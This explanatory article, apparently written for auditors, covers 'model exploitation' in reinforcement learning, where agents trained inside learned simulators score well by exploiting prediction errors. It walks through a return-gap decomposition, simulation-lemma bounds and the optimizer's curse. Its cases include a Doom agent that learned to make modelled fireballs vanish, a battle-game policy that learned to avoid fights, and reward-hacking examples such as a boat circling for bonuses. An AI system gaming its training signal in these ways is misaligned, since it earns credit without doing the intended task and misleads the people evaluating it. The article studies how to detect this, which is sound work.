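# Separating real gains from simulator error in agents trained in learned models

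## Simulated return, real return and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Trial and error in the real world is slow and expensive, and with a heavy robot or a sick patient it is dangerous. Many researchers therefore train a neural network, called a learned model or world model, on recorded experience to predict what the environment will do after each action, and let the agent practise on the predictions. Training on predicted experience dates back at least to Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton published in 1990, which mixed real steps with predicted ones. Newer systems rely more heavily on the predictions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 as examples of agents that update their policies using only predicted experience.

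Learned models contain errors, so an agent that scores well in one may have become better at the task, or it may have found situations where the model's predictions are wrong in its favour. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell these apart. The auditor needs to work out how much each contributes to an improvement in the score, and what information is required to do so.

### One agent, two returns

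Suppose a cart carries parcels across a warehouse floor. Its state at any moment is its position, speed, load and battery charge. The cart takes an action, such as turning or speeding up, and the floor and the motors determine its next state. It also receives a reward, say ten points for a delivered parcel and a deduction for a collision. The cart's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

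The return is the total reward over a run, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a little below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers treat this sum as an effective horizon, a rough count of the steps that matter. The value function V gives the expected return from each state if the cart starts there and follows its policy.

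Suppose engineers have logs of many trips. They train one network, the learned dynamics model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. If a simple formula determines the points, they can keep the formula. If the points come from camera images or human ratings, they train a second network, the learned reward model, to predict them. Running the policy step by step in the learned models produces a rollout. The policy's simulated return is its average discounted total of points over many rollouts, and its real return is what it earns on the actual floor.

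### Splitting a gain in two

Write S for the simulated return of a policy and R for its real return. The return gap is the difference between them, G = S − R, so S = R + G for every policy. Subtracting this equation for an early policy from the same equation for a later one gives

S(later) − S(early) = [R(later) − R(early)] + [G(later) − G(early)]

On the left is the simulated gain. The first bracket on the right is the surviving gain, the part of the improvement that also appears on the real floor. The second bracket is the growth of the return gap, or error-driven gain. Suppose the cart's scores are these:

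| | Simulated return | Real return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Later policy | 95 | 62 | 33 |
| Change | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The cart's score rose by 40 points in simulation. Of those, 12 were real improvement and 28 came from simulator error.

The equation holds by definition, whatever caused the numbers. Either part can be negative. If the later policy had earned only 45 on the real floor, the surviving gain would be −5 and the error-driven gain 45. Both parts also depend on which early policy the auditor picks as the baseline. Real returns are averages over a limited number of real runs, which cost money. If each of the two real averages has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of their difference is a little over 4, so the surviving gain of 12 could plausibly be from about 4 to 20.

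A gap that stays the same does no harm to the comparison. Imagine a reward model that adds five points to every run, whatever the cart does. Every policy then scores five too many, the gap never grows, and a real improvement of 12 shows up in simulation as exactly 12. Training cannot exploit the bonus, because no change of behaviour makes it any larger. Optimisation feeds on errors that differ from one policy to another. (A constant bias can still mislead a manager who wants to know whether the cart clears some fixed standard.)

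Simulator error can also grow with performance without changing the order of policies. If the model inflates every return by half, real returns of 50 and 62 become 75 and 93. Six of the 18 points gained come from error, but the better policy still scores higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable only if it reverses the real ranking of two policies. The table above shows no reversal, since the later policy is also better on the floor. Whether the inflation matters depends on the decision. The simulated scores correctly identify the better policy, but someone who used them to check a requirement of 80 points before running the cart near staff would approve a policy that really earns 62.

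### Where the gap arises, step by step

The gap is a sum of contributions from single steps. This result builds on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for Markov decision processes, the standard setting in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They bounded the gap by showing that if every transition probability and reward in the model is close enough to the truth, every policy's return in the model is close to its real return. They needed the bound to decide how often an exploring agent must visit a state before counting it as known. Later work replaced the bound with an exact equation for the gap. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) state it in *MOPO* for a model with correct rewards and wrong dynamics, and Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) include wrong rewards in *Model-Advantage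 and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

One way to derive it is to let the cart run its first k steps inside the model and then switch to the real floor for good. With k = 0 the result is the real return. As k grows without limit, the result approaches the simulated return. The gap must therefore equal the sum of all the changes that come from moving the switch one step later, and each such move alters a single step. In state s the cart takes action a, collects the model's reward r̂ instead of the real reward r, and lands in the next state that the model predicts instead of the true one. From there on it is on the real floor in both cases, so its further earnings are the real value V of wherever it landed. The error of that one step is

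e(s, a) = [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)] + γ · [mean V over predicted next states − mean V over true next states]

and the gap is the discounted sum

G = expected value of e(s₀, a₀) + γ·e(s₁, a₁) + γ²·e(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy visits inside the model.

Suppose the cart takes a wet corner at full speed on the third step of a rollout. The model predicts that the cart will come out in the next aisle, a state with a real value of 40. On the real floor, it skids into a shelf, a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and correct rewards, the step error is 0.9 × 30 = 27. Discounted by two steps, this error contributes about 22 points to the gap.

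A prediction error adds to the gap in the formula only if it makes the predicted state's value differ from the real one's. A model that gets the colour of every shelf wrong adds nothing to the gap if colour doesn't affect deliveries. The usual training objective penalises a predicted state for differing from the observed one even when the two have the same value, so Modhe and colleagues train dynamics models to match value instead. Step errors can also cancel. A gap near zero may come from an accurate model or from two large errors of opposite sign, and in the second case a small change of policy can stop them from cancelling.

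An auditor may lack almost everything needed to compute this sum. Finding the visited states requires running the policy inside the model, and a developer may hand over only final scores. Computing the reward error requires the true reward in situations the model made up, which is easy to get from a formula but harder when a person has to judge an imagined scene. The true next state is harder still to get, because someone would have to put the real cart into the imagined state, take the action and observe the result. Kearns and Singh regard even a "reset" button that returns an agent to its starting states as an assumption that makes learning easier. This test would need a button that could put the cart into any state the model can produce, including some that cannot physically occur.

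The remaining term is V, the real value of states that the cart may never have visited. To measure it, the auditor would have to run the policy on the real floor from each of those states. Yu and colleagues therefore regard V as unavailable and replace it with an upper bound that depends only on the error in the dynamics.

Modhe and colleagues also use a mirror form of the identity, in which the states come from real runs and the values from the model. At each real step, the auditor compares the model's value for the state that actually followed with its values for the predicted next states. This requires no resets, only the model and a record of the audited policy at work on the real floor. Anyone with such a record can already average the real returns and calculate the gap, but the mirror form also shows at which steps the predictions went wrong. One practical weakness is that the value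 estimates can become outdated as the model changes. Modhe and colleagues, who approximated the model's value function with another network, had to refit that network during model training for this reason.

### What bounds can and cannot tell an auditor

If those ingredients are missing, theory still offers a ceiling on the gap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form of the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest reward error, and let ε_T be the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. Then the gap, in either direction, is at most

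ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rates reward error as less severe than dynamics error because reward error grows linearly with the effective horizon, while dynamics error grows quadratically.

For long horizons, the bound is too loose to be useful. If γ = 0.99, rewards are perfect, and the model misplaces one percent of the probability at every step (ε_T = 0.02), the bound is 99, while the maximum return is 100. Lobel and Parr traced the looseness to the usual proof, which lets misplaced probability accumulate until the total exceeds 1. They instead tracked the overlap between the predicted and real state distributions, which retains at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 at each step, and obtained a bound that is the tightest possible without further assumptions. With the same figures, it is about 50. The gap reaches this bound when the agent stays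 forever in a state with reward 1 in one environment, but in the other has a one percent chance per step of slipping into a state with reward 0.

Both versions also assume that somebody knows the model's worst error over all states. In practice, engineers measure error on data collected by an earlier policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this case, with one term for the model's error on that data and another for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected it. Training increases this difference. The gap can therefore widen as the policy improves, even if the model passes every test on held-out logs, because the new policy takes the cart to states with little recorded data.

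An upper bound on the gap can be much larger than the gap itself. Timor and colleagues derived a bound with separate coefficients for dynamics error and reward error, for deterministic systems in which small changes of state have limited effects. They compared it with the true gap in 525 test configurations. The bound held in all of them, but at the median it was about 65 times too large. A low bound would therefore reassure an auditor, but a high one is no evidence that the gap is large.

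### Why the best-scoring policy looks too good

Choosing the policy with the best score produces an inflated estimate even if the model's errors favour no policy and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis, where managers rank projects by estimated value.

Suppose ten cart policies each have a real return of 60, and their simulated returns are normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten simulated returns is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 75. The winner therefore appears to beat a typical candidate by 15 points, though its real gain is zero. With twenty candidates, the winner's average simulated return rises to about 79. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the standard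 deviation of the noise.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of the general case, following Smith and Winkler. The proof compares the chosen policy with the truly best policy. The chosen policy's score is at least as high and its real return is no higher, so its real return minus its score cannot exceed the same difference for the best policy. That difference averages zero for the best policy, because which policy is best does not depend on the scores. The chosen policy's real return must therefore be lower than its score on average, unless the chosen policy is always the best one.

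Real differences between the candidates weaken the effect. With three equally good options and noise of one standard deviation, the winner's estimated value is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The excess falls to 0.54 if the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they lie two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had understated the last two as 0.22 and 0.05.

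A decision can be the best available even when the naive estimate of its worth is too high, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). An auditor who finds an error-driven gain should not conclude at once that the agent has discovered a specific flaw in the model, because part of the gain may be what any selection among noisy scores would produce.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also contains a remedy, which is to choose the policy on one set of estimates and score it on a second, independent set. This removes the disappointment on average. Independent estimates are hard to get from learned models. Fresh rollouts in the same model remove the effect of lucky runs, but they repeat the model's own errors, which are fixed in its weights. A second model trained on the same logs has the same blind spots where the logs contain little data. Trials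 on the real floor avoid both problems, provided nobody uses their results to choose again among the candidates and then reports the winner's score from those same trials.

Gradual training differs from choosing among ten separate candidates, so the 15 points do not predict what will happen with a trained agent. Successive policies are similar and share most of their errors, which reduces the effect. But training makes many thousands of updates, each of which moves the policy towards a higher score and so towards any region the model overrates. Over a long training run, the second tendency is probably stronger in most cases, though the balance depends on the model.

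### Three places for an error to enter

The step-by-step identity covers two kinds of error, in the dynamics and in the rewards. Many systems have a third, because developers often stop rollouts early and replace the remaining rewards with a learned value estimate, which is called bootstrapping. The derivation with the movable switch also shows that if the rollout stops after H steps, the gap is the sum of the first H step errors plus γᴴ times the average difference between the estimated and the real value of the final state. A short rollout keeps dynamics errors from accumulating, but with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, about 90% of any error in the value estimate still enters the score.

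Value estimates also tend to be too high. Q-learning, which is often used to train them, updates the estimate for one action from the highest estimate among the next actions, so the optimizer's curse applies at every update. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning counters this with two estimates learned from different data, one to pick the action and the other to evaluate it.

The kind of error in a reward model matters more than its size. Timor and colleagues proved that random errors which average to zero don't change the expected direction of a basic policy update. They only add noise, which more rollouts reduce. But if the error is systematic, for example if the cart's reward model credits parcels that land beside the shelf as well as those on it, averaging over more rollouts only makes the training more certain to favour sloppy deliveries.

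### Wrong model, wrong objective

Model exploitation is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which the agent does well by an objective that poorly represents what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking with the environment held fixed and only the reward function in error. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner, but its programmed reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (one point against none), even though it is worth less to the owner (one point against two). A better simulator would not help, because the robot already predicts the results of its cleaning correctly. A related term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use in *Specification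 gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

The return gap does not show whether an agent earns its reward by doing the intended task. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the track. If the boat were trained in a perfect simulator of that game, it would earn the same return in the simulator and the real game. The gap would be zero and all of the gain would carry over, even though the boat would still not follow the track.

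Whether a learned reward model's errors count as part of the gap depends on how the real trials are scored. If warehouse staff count the parcels on the shelves, the reward model's mistakes become part of the gap. If the same reward model scores the real runs, the reward term in the identity is zero by construction, and sloppy deliveries are counted as surviving gain. An auditor should ask how the developer scored the real runs before trusting any split.

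### What an audit has to find out

The auditor can use the split to calculate the size of the error-driven part from the simulated and real returns of both policies, without access to the model's internals. Finding whether the error arises in the dynamics, the reward model or the value estimate, and at which steps, requires access to the networks and either resets of the real environment or a record of real runs. To detect the error before deployment, when the real return is not yet available, the auditor has to rely on a substitute such as ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several models trained on the same data. Such a substitute is trustworthy only to the extent that it has matched the real gap in cases where both were measured.

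## The Doom agent that scored well only in its own model (2018)

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game, then compared how long they survived in the model and in the real game. Some agents lasted almost to the time limit in the model but died within six seconds in the game.

In the task, Take Cover, monsters shoot fireballs at the player from the far side of a room. The player can move left, move right or stay put. It earns one point for each time step it survives, with no discounting, so its return equals its survival time. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about 60 seconds. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive runs.

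### An encoder, a predictor and a small controller

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of the game by a policy that chose actions at random. They then used the recordings to train two networks, one after the other. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses each screen image into 64 numbers and can reconstruct an approximate image from them. This process loses some detail, including the exact number of monsters.

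The second is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It uses the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory to predict the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player dies. For each number it outputs a mixture of five bell curves, and the simulation picks one curve at random according to their weights and draws a value from it. A mixture suits a game with sudden events because one curve can represent a monster firing and another the monster not firing.

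The model handles death more crudely, ending the run only if the predicted probability of death is above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing the outcome at random, since death is unlikely at any single step. But it also means that the agent isn't penalized in the model for entering a state with a 45% predicted chance of death.

The third part, the controller, chooses the action. It is a linear formula that takes the 64 numbers and the recurrent network's memory as input. It has 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million in the recurrent network and about 4.4 million in the encoder. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the controller's weights while the model stayed fixed. In each generation, 64 versions of the controller played 16 runs each inside the model, and the algorithm used the versions that survived longest on average to produce the next generation.

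### Fireballs that went out

In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the modelled monsters from firing any fireballs in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither way of moving has this effect in the real game.

Two features of the set-up made the trick easier to find. The recordings came from a random player, so they contained few of the movement patterns typical of a trained controller, and the model's predictions for those patterns were largely guesswork. The controller could also read the model's entire memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. Evolution could select controllers whose movements pushed that memory into states that produced no fireballs.

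### Scores at five temperatures

Their defence was to make the model more random. A setting called temperature, written τ (tau), controls how the simulation samples from the mixture. At τ = 1 it uses the curves as the network learned them. A lower temperature favours the likeliest curve and narrows all of them, while a higher one evens out the weights and widens the curves. (Language models have a similar setting, including those that play the user in tests of language agents.)

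Suppose the "monster fires" curve has a weight of 5% and the "holds fire" curve 95%. The usual formula raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1.3, the chance of firing rises to about 9%. At τ = 0.5 it drops to about 0.3%, and at τ = 0.1 to less than one in a trillion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and ran each agent 100 times in the real game. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs, and the last column is the simulated return minus the real return.

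| Temperature | Simulated return | Real return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | not reported | 210 ± 108 | unknown |

The simulated return falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the real return peaks at τ = 1.15. The two returns give opposite orders for eight of the ten pairs of settings. A developer who chose by simulated return would pick τ = 0.10 and get an agent that survives 193 steps, when τ = 1.15 gives 1,092. Temperature is therefore a defence that the developer has to tune with real trials, or at least with some evidence from outside the model.

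Choosing the setting with the smallest gap would not select the best agent either. At τ = 1.30, the returns in the learned model and the real game almost match, but that agent survives 339 fewer steps in the real game than the one trained at 1.15. The returns may match because the model produces too few dangerous fireballs and too many random deaths, and these errors cancel.

The standard deviations are large because some runs end early and others reach the limit. With 100 runs, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 56 steps for the real return at τ = 1.15. Its lead of 224 steps over τ = 1.00 is about three times the standard error of the difference. The scores of 193 for the agent at τ = 0.10 and 210 for the random policy are too close to tell apart with samples of this size, although Ha and Schmidhuber describe that agent as worse than random.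 The table also appears to rest on one trained agent per temperature. If so, these error estimates don't include variation between training runs.

### Why some randomness helped and more did not

The fireball trick probably depends on a precise series of movements affecting the model's memory the same way each time. When the next state is more random, the same movements succeed in some runs and fail in others, so the failures lower the controller's score, which was an average over 16 runs. Dodging a visible fireball still works when the fireball's path varies. A higher temperature also brings back rare events, such as a monster firing, that a low temperature suppresses. In the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature setting as a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

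At high temperatures, fireballs swerve unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. These deaths happen to good and bad controllers alike, so the scores give the evolutionary algorithm less information about which ones to keep. The agent trained at τ = 1.30 still learned something useful, since it survived more than three times as long as the random policy. It was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 steps compared with 556 at τ = 1.15, so a user who mainly wants to avoid very short runs might prefer it.

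Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, tried another source of randomness on the same task. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only while the network is learning. Wellmer and Kwok kept it on while the controller practised and drew a new selection at every step, so the model changed slightly each time. The controller's real return over 1,000 runs was 933 ± 552, compared with 849 ± 499 for one trained in an ordinary model.

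More dropout during practice made the model less accurate, yet real returns rose until the dropout rate reached between 10% and 20%. This is good evidence that randomness helps by making the model's errors harder to exploit, even though it adds to them. Too much randomness can still hurt. Wellmer and Kwok added noise directly to the model's predicted states in a car-racing game, and a little noise raised the real return from 399 to 455, but much more noise cut it to 147.

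Wellmer and Kwok also report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their score of 849 with an ordinary model is close to Ha and Schmidhuber's 868 at τ = 1.00, which gives that row some independent support. Their follow-up provides no such support for the peak of 1,092 at τ = 1.15. The exact best temperature is less certain than the collapse at low temperatures, which is far too large to be chance.

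### What two scores can tell an auditor

Running each agent in both the model and the game was enough to measure its total return gap. The test was quick because the "real" environment was itself a computer game, and a hundred runs of at most a minute each take less than two hours.

Calculating the error-driven gain also requires a baseline. The natural one is the random policy, but the table omits its simulated return. The agent trained at τ = 1.15 had a real return 882 steps higher than the random policy's, but we don't know how much its simulated return rose over the same training.

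This missing number matters most at τ = 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this temperature the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, so a random policy would presumably also survive for nearly 2,100 steps. In that case, training would have added almost nothing to the simulated return, and the gap of 1,893 would have existed from the start. The agent would not have exploited anything, because every policy would score almost perfectly in the model.

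At τ = 0.50 the gap is almost as large, but the cause is less clear. The monsters may again have been nearly harmless to any policy, or the agent may have learned to stop them from firing. An auditor could tell which by running the random policy in the model, without running the real game again. If the random policy survives, the simulator needs repair before anyone trains in it, but if it dies early, training created most of the gap.

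The reversed rankings do not prove exploitation in the strict sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* either. Each row of the table uses a different simulator, because changing the temperature changes the next-state probabilities. To test for a reversal within one model, Ha and Schmidhuber would have had to run all five agents at the same temperature.

Each gap also combines several errors. Survival in the model is longer when monsters don't fire, when fireballs vanish, and when the network rates a hit as less than 50% likely to kill. Unexplained deaths make it shorter. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed the agent using the fireball trick, which shows that this error existed but not how many of the extra steps it explains.

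### Warnings from 1990 and 1995

Schmidhuber had worried about imperfect models long before this experiment. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) described a controller network that learns through a model, a second network that predicts the effects of the controller's actions. If both learn at once, errors in the model can push the controller in the wrong direction. Schmidhuber thought this tolerable as long as the model kept improving. He saw a greater danger in the controller settling on a poor action and repeating it, because the model would then get no data about the alternatives and its errors would go uncorrected.

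In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, he called this a deadlock and proposed adding an adjustable amount of randomness to the controller's actions so that it would keep exploring. He considered it safer to train the model first and the controller afterwards. Ha and Schmidhuber used that order in 2018, but once the model stops training, errors such as the vanishing fireballs go uncorrected. For harder tasks, they suggested alternating between the two, with the trained agent collecting new real data for retraining the model.

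Roboticists met the problem in hand-built simulators. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in a simulator with no noise, with noise matched to measurements of the real robot, or with twice that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with matched noise and 6.8 with double noise. For steering towards a light, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Matched noise gave the best scores on both tasks, but the evidence is modest because there were five evolutionary runs per condition and the researchers judged the scores themselves.

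The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Without noise, one simulated robot circled the room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and because its controller did not use the sensors on one side, it ran into things. With double noise, a light-seeking controller came to depend on the noise, which regularly pushed both of its light readings high enough to drive it forward. The noise on the real robot was too small to do this, so the robot jittered from side to side and barely advanced. The extra noise removed one kind of exploit but made another possible, which is a reason not to assume that a high temperature is safe.

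This problem later became known as "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the term to Ha and Schmidhuber's work and to a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, who tried to limit the problem by keeping simulated rollouts short.

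## Short and long simulated rollouts: a hopping robot and a ten-hero game

The Doom agents practised for up to 2,100 steps at a time in a model that was no longer being trained. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) kept rollouts to a few steps and retrained the model as the agent improved. Their policy for a simulated hopping robot showed no sign of exploiting the model. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) returned to long rollouts of 1,400 steps for a battle game with ten heroes. That policy won most of its real games when it played from one side of the map, but only after Kieto had dealt with repeated exploitation of the model.

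### Branching from real states

Janner and colleagues call their method model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it visits. The algorithm then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each for k steps inside the model. It does this 400 times for every real step, and the policy learns from the predicted steps. A task can last 1,000 steps, but the model never predicts more than k steps ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that bootstrapping has to cover the later rewards.

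Rollouts are kept short because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors compound. Suppose the model of the warehouse cart misplaces it by 1 millimetre per step, and any existing error is multiplied by L at each step. After H steps the error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹ millimetres. With L = 1.02, it can reach 17 millimetres after 15 steps, 2.6 metres after 200, and about a kilometre after 500, which would make the prediction useless. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 millimetres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that long rollouts amplify small errors quickly unless the dynamics shrink them.

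### How long a branch should be

Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return of the branched rollouts. With its terms collected, the limit is

2·r_max · [γᵏ·ε_π/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m/(1−γ)]

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step on the states that the new policy visits. The first term shrinks as k grows, because a longer branch gives the new policy more time to move from the old policy's states to its own. The second term grows because model errors add up.

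Lengthening a branch from k to k + 1 steps therefore tightens the limit only if γᵏ·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change ε_π of 0.10, the best length is 69 steps if the model error ε_m is 0.05, and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the model error is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

If developers know the model's error only on the old policy's data, the proof must add twice the policy change to that error, and it then doesn't justify a simulated branch of any length. Janner and colleagues therefore trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and tracked the model's error. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. The theoretical case for using a model therefore depends on measuring its error on the states the new policy visits.

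### The hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them produced a worse policy. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

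To look for exploitation, Janner and colleagues compared a trained policy's cumulative reward in the model and in the real environment, and found the two highly correlated. This is limited evidence against exploitation, because cumulative reward rises in both places for as long as the robot keeps hopping, so the two would correlate even if a gap were opening between them. The results on their other tasks are more persuasive, because returns tended to be lower in the model than in the real environment, and a policy that exploited the model's errors should earn higher returns in the model. But error can still contribute to simulated improvement when the gap, simulated return minus real return, is negative. If the gap moved from −20 to −5 during training, 15 points of the simulated improvement would come from error. Janner and colleagues did not report how the gap compared with an earlier policy's.

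Spieler and Behnke (2026) ran a similar check on a planner in *Dream-MPC*. At each step, the planner improves five candidate sequences of 15 actions inside a learned model, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum must swing upright, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They attribute this to the short horizon and constant replanning. But the planner averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task, so there was little success to overestimate.

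These checks show that exploitation is not automatic, but they don't establish that short rollouts are safe in general. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with single-step rollouts on another set of simulated robots, the DeepMind Control Suite. On six tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although the same learning algorithm without a model did. In the two of those tasks that involved a hopping robot, the model's error was larger than the quantities it was predicting.

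In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced part of the failure to the reward predictions. One network predicted both the next state and the reward, and because their numerical scales were very different, training gave the reward too little weight. On a task in which a humanoid must stand up, predicted rewards clustered near zero while real rewards were well above it. The simulated return was too low, so the model error did harm without the agent exploiting it. Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly, rather than the change in state, let MBPO beat the model-free algorithm on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, but it still failed on the two hopping tasks.

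### A battle game learned in 1,400-tick rollouts

Kieto's game is a multiplayer online battle arena. Two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes guarded by towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. The game advances in ticks and stops after 6,000. One policy controls all five heroes of a team and plays against the policy that comes with the game.

The learned model predicts the position, health and other properties of all 206 units on the map at every tick. Hand-written rules supply a few regular events, such as the arrival of new troops. Kieto first trained the model on 2,000 games played by the supplied policy, scripted bots and random players. He then trained the new policy only inside the model, in episodes of 1,400 ticks, whereas Dreamer-family agents typically train on simulated rollouts of 15 to 20 steps. Kieto used real games to retrain the model and to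 choose between versions of the policy.

The final policy won 421 of 600 real games, or 70.2% (95% confidence interval 66.4% to 73.7%). This result is for one opponent and one side of the map, radiant. The policy won no games from the other side, dire. The game favors radiant. When the supplied policy plays itself, radiant wins every time, and in less than half the time that Kieto's policy needs. But playing as radiant is not enough to win, because an untrained policy won none of its 300 games from that side.

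Kieto counted only games on random seeds that had not been used to make any choice. One earlier policy won 45% of its games on the seeds used for selection but 34% on unused seeds, as the optimizer's curse would predict. The project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions, so it doesn't show that long rollouts reduce the need for real experience.

### Accurate on old games, wrong on new ones

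On its training games, the original model predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted really happened. Kieto then tested it on 100 real games that were played by the final policy and were new to every version of the model. The test started the model from a real state, fed it the recorded actions of all ten heroes, and compared its predictions with what had happened. Because the actions were the same, any difference came from the model. On these games, the original model predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls.

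| Model | Predicted falls ÷ real falls | Predicted falls that happened | Error in hero position (cells) | Error in hero health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.79 | 29% | 22.8 | 127.5 |
| After first retraining | 1.27 | 40% | 13.6 | 79.6 |
| Continuously retrained | 1.16 | 52% | 9.7 | 69.4 |
| "Nothing changes" | – | – | 28.5 | 104.9 |

The last two columns give errors after 200 ticks. For hero health, the original model did worse than a forecast that nothing would change.

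The model overcounts tower falls for the new policy but did not for the policies that supplied its data. Since the new policy earned reward for bringing down towers, this error raises its simulated return. A return gap that is small for the old policies and large for the new one points to error-driven gain. The error on the new games would not be enough to show exploitation, because the model might be equally wrong for every policy, as the Doom model probably was at the lowest temperature. In that case, training would not have widened the return gap. The model's accuracy on the old games makes this unlikely, at least for towers.

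The direction of the error matters because any new policy reaches unfamiliar states, where the model will make mistakes. Some of these will lower the score, but unfamiliarity could also produce a favourable error by chance. To check, an auditor could run the same test on a policy that plays just as differently from the training data but has never trained in the model. If its errors have no consistent direction, optimisation is the likelier cause of the favourable error. Kieto did not report such a test. The final policy had also done much of its training in later versions of the model, so 1.79 may understate the error for a policy trained only in the original.

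Like the mirror form of the step-by-step identity, this diagnostic requires only the model and recordings of the audited policy's real games. It cannot measure the size of the error-driven gain because it counts towers rather than return.

### Retraining the model and anchoring the policy

Kieto's first remedy was to retrain the model continuously, drawing a quarter of each training batch from the current policy's hundred most recent real games. To measure the benefit, Kieto froze the original model and a retrained one, and trained the same starting policy in each for 40 updates, twice per model. The policies trained in the original model won 49.0% of their real games, and those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7). The interval accounts for chance variation in the 600 games per model, but two training runs per model are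 too few to show reliably how much results vary between runs.

The starting policy had won 53%, so the surviving gain was about −4 points after training in the original model and about +5 after training in the retrained model. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Retraining alone did not prevent exploitation. Two runs with continuous retraining repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights, which scored well in simulation because the model overestimated what heroes gained by gathering experience in safety and the reward function penalised deaths.

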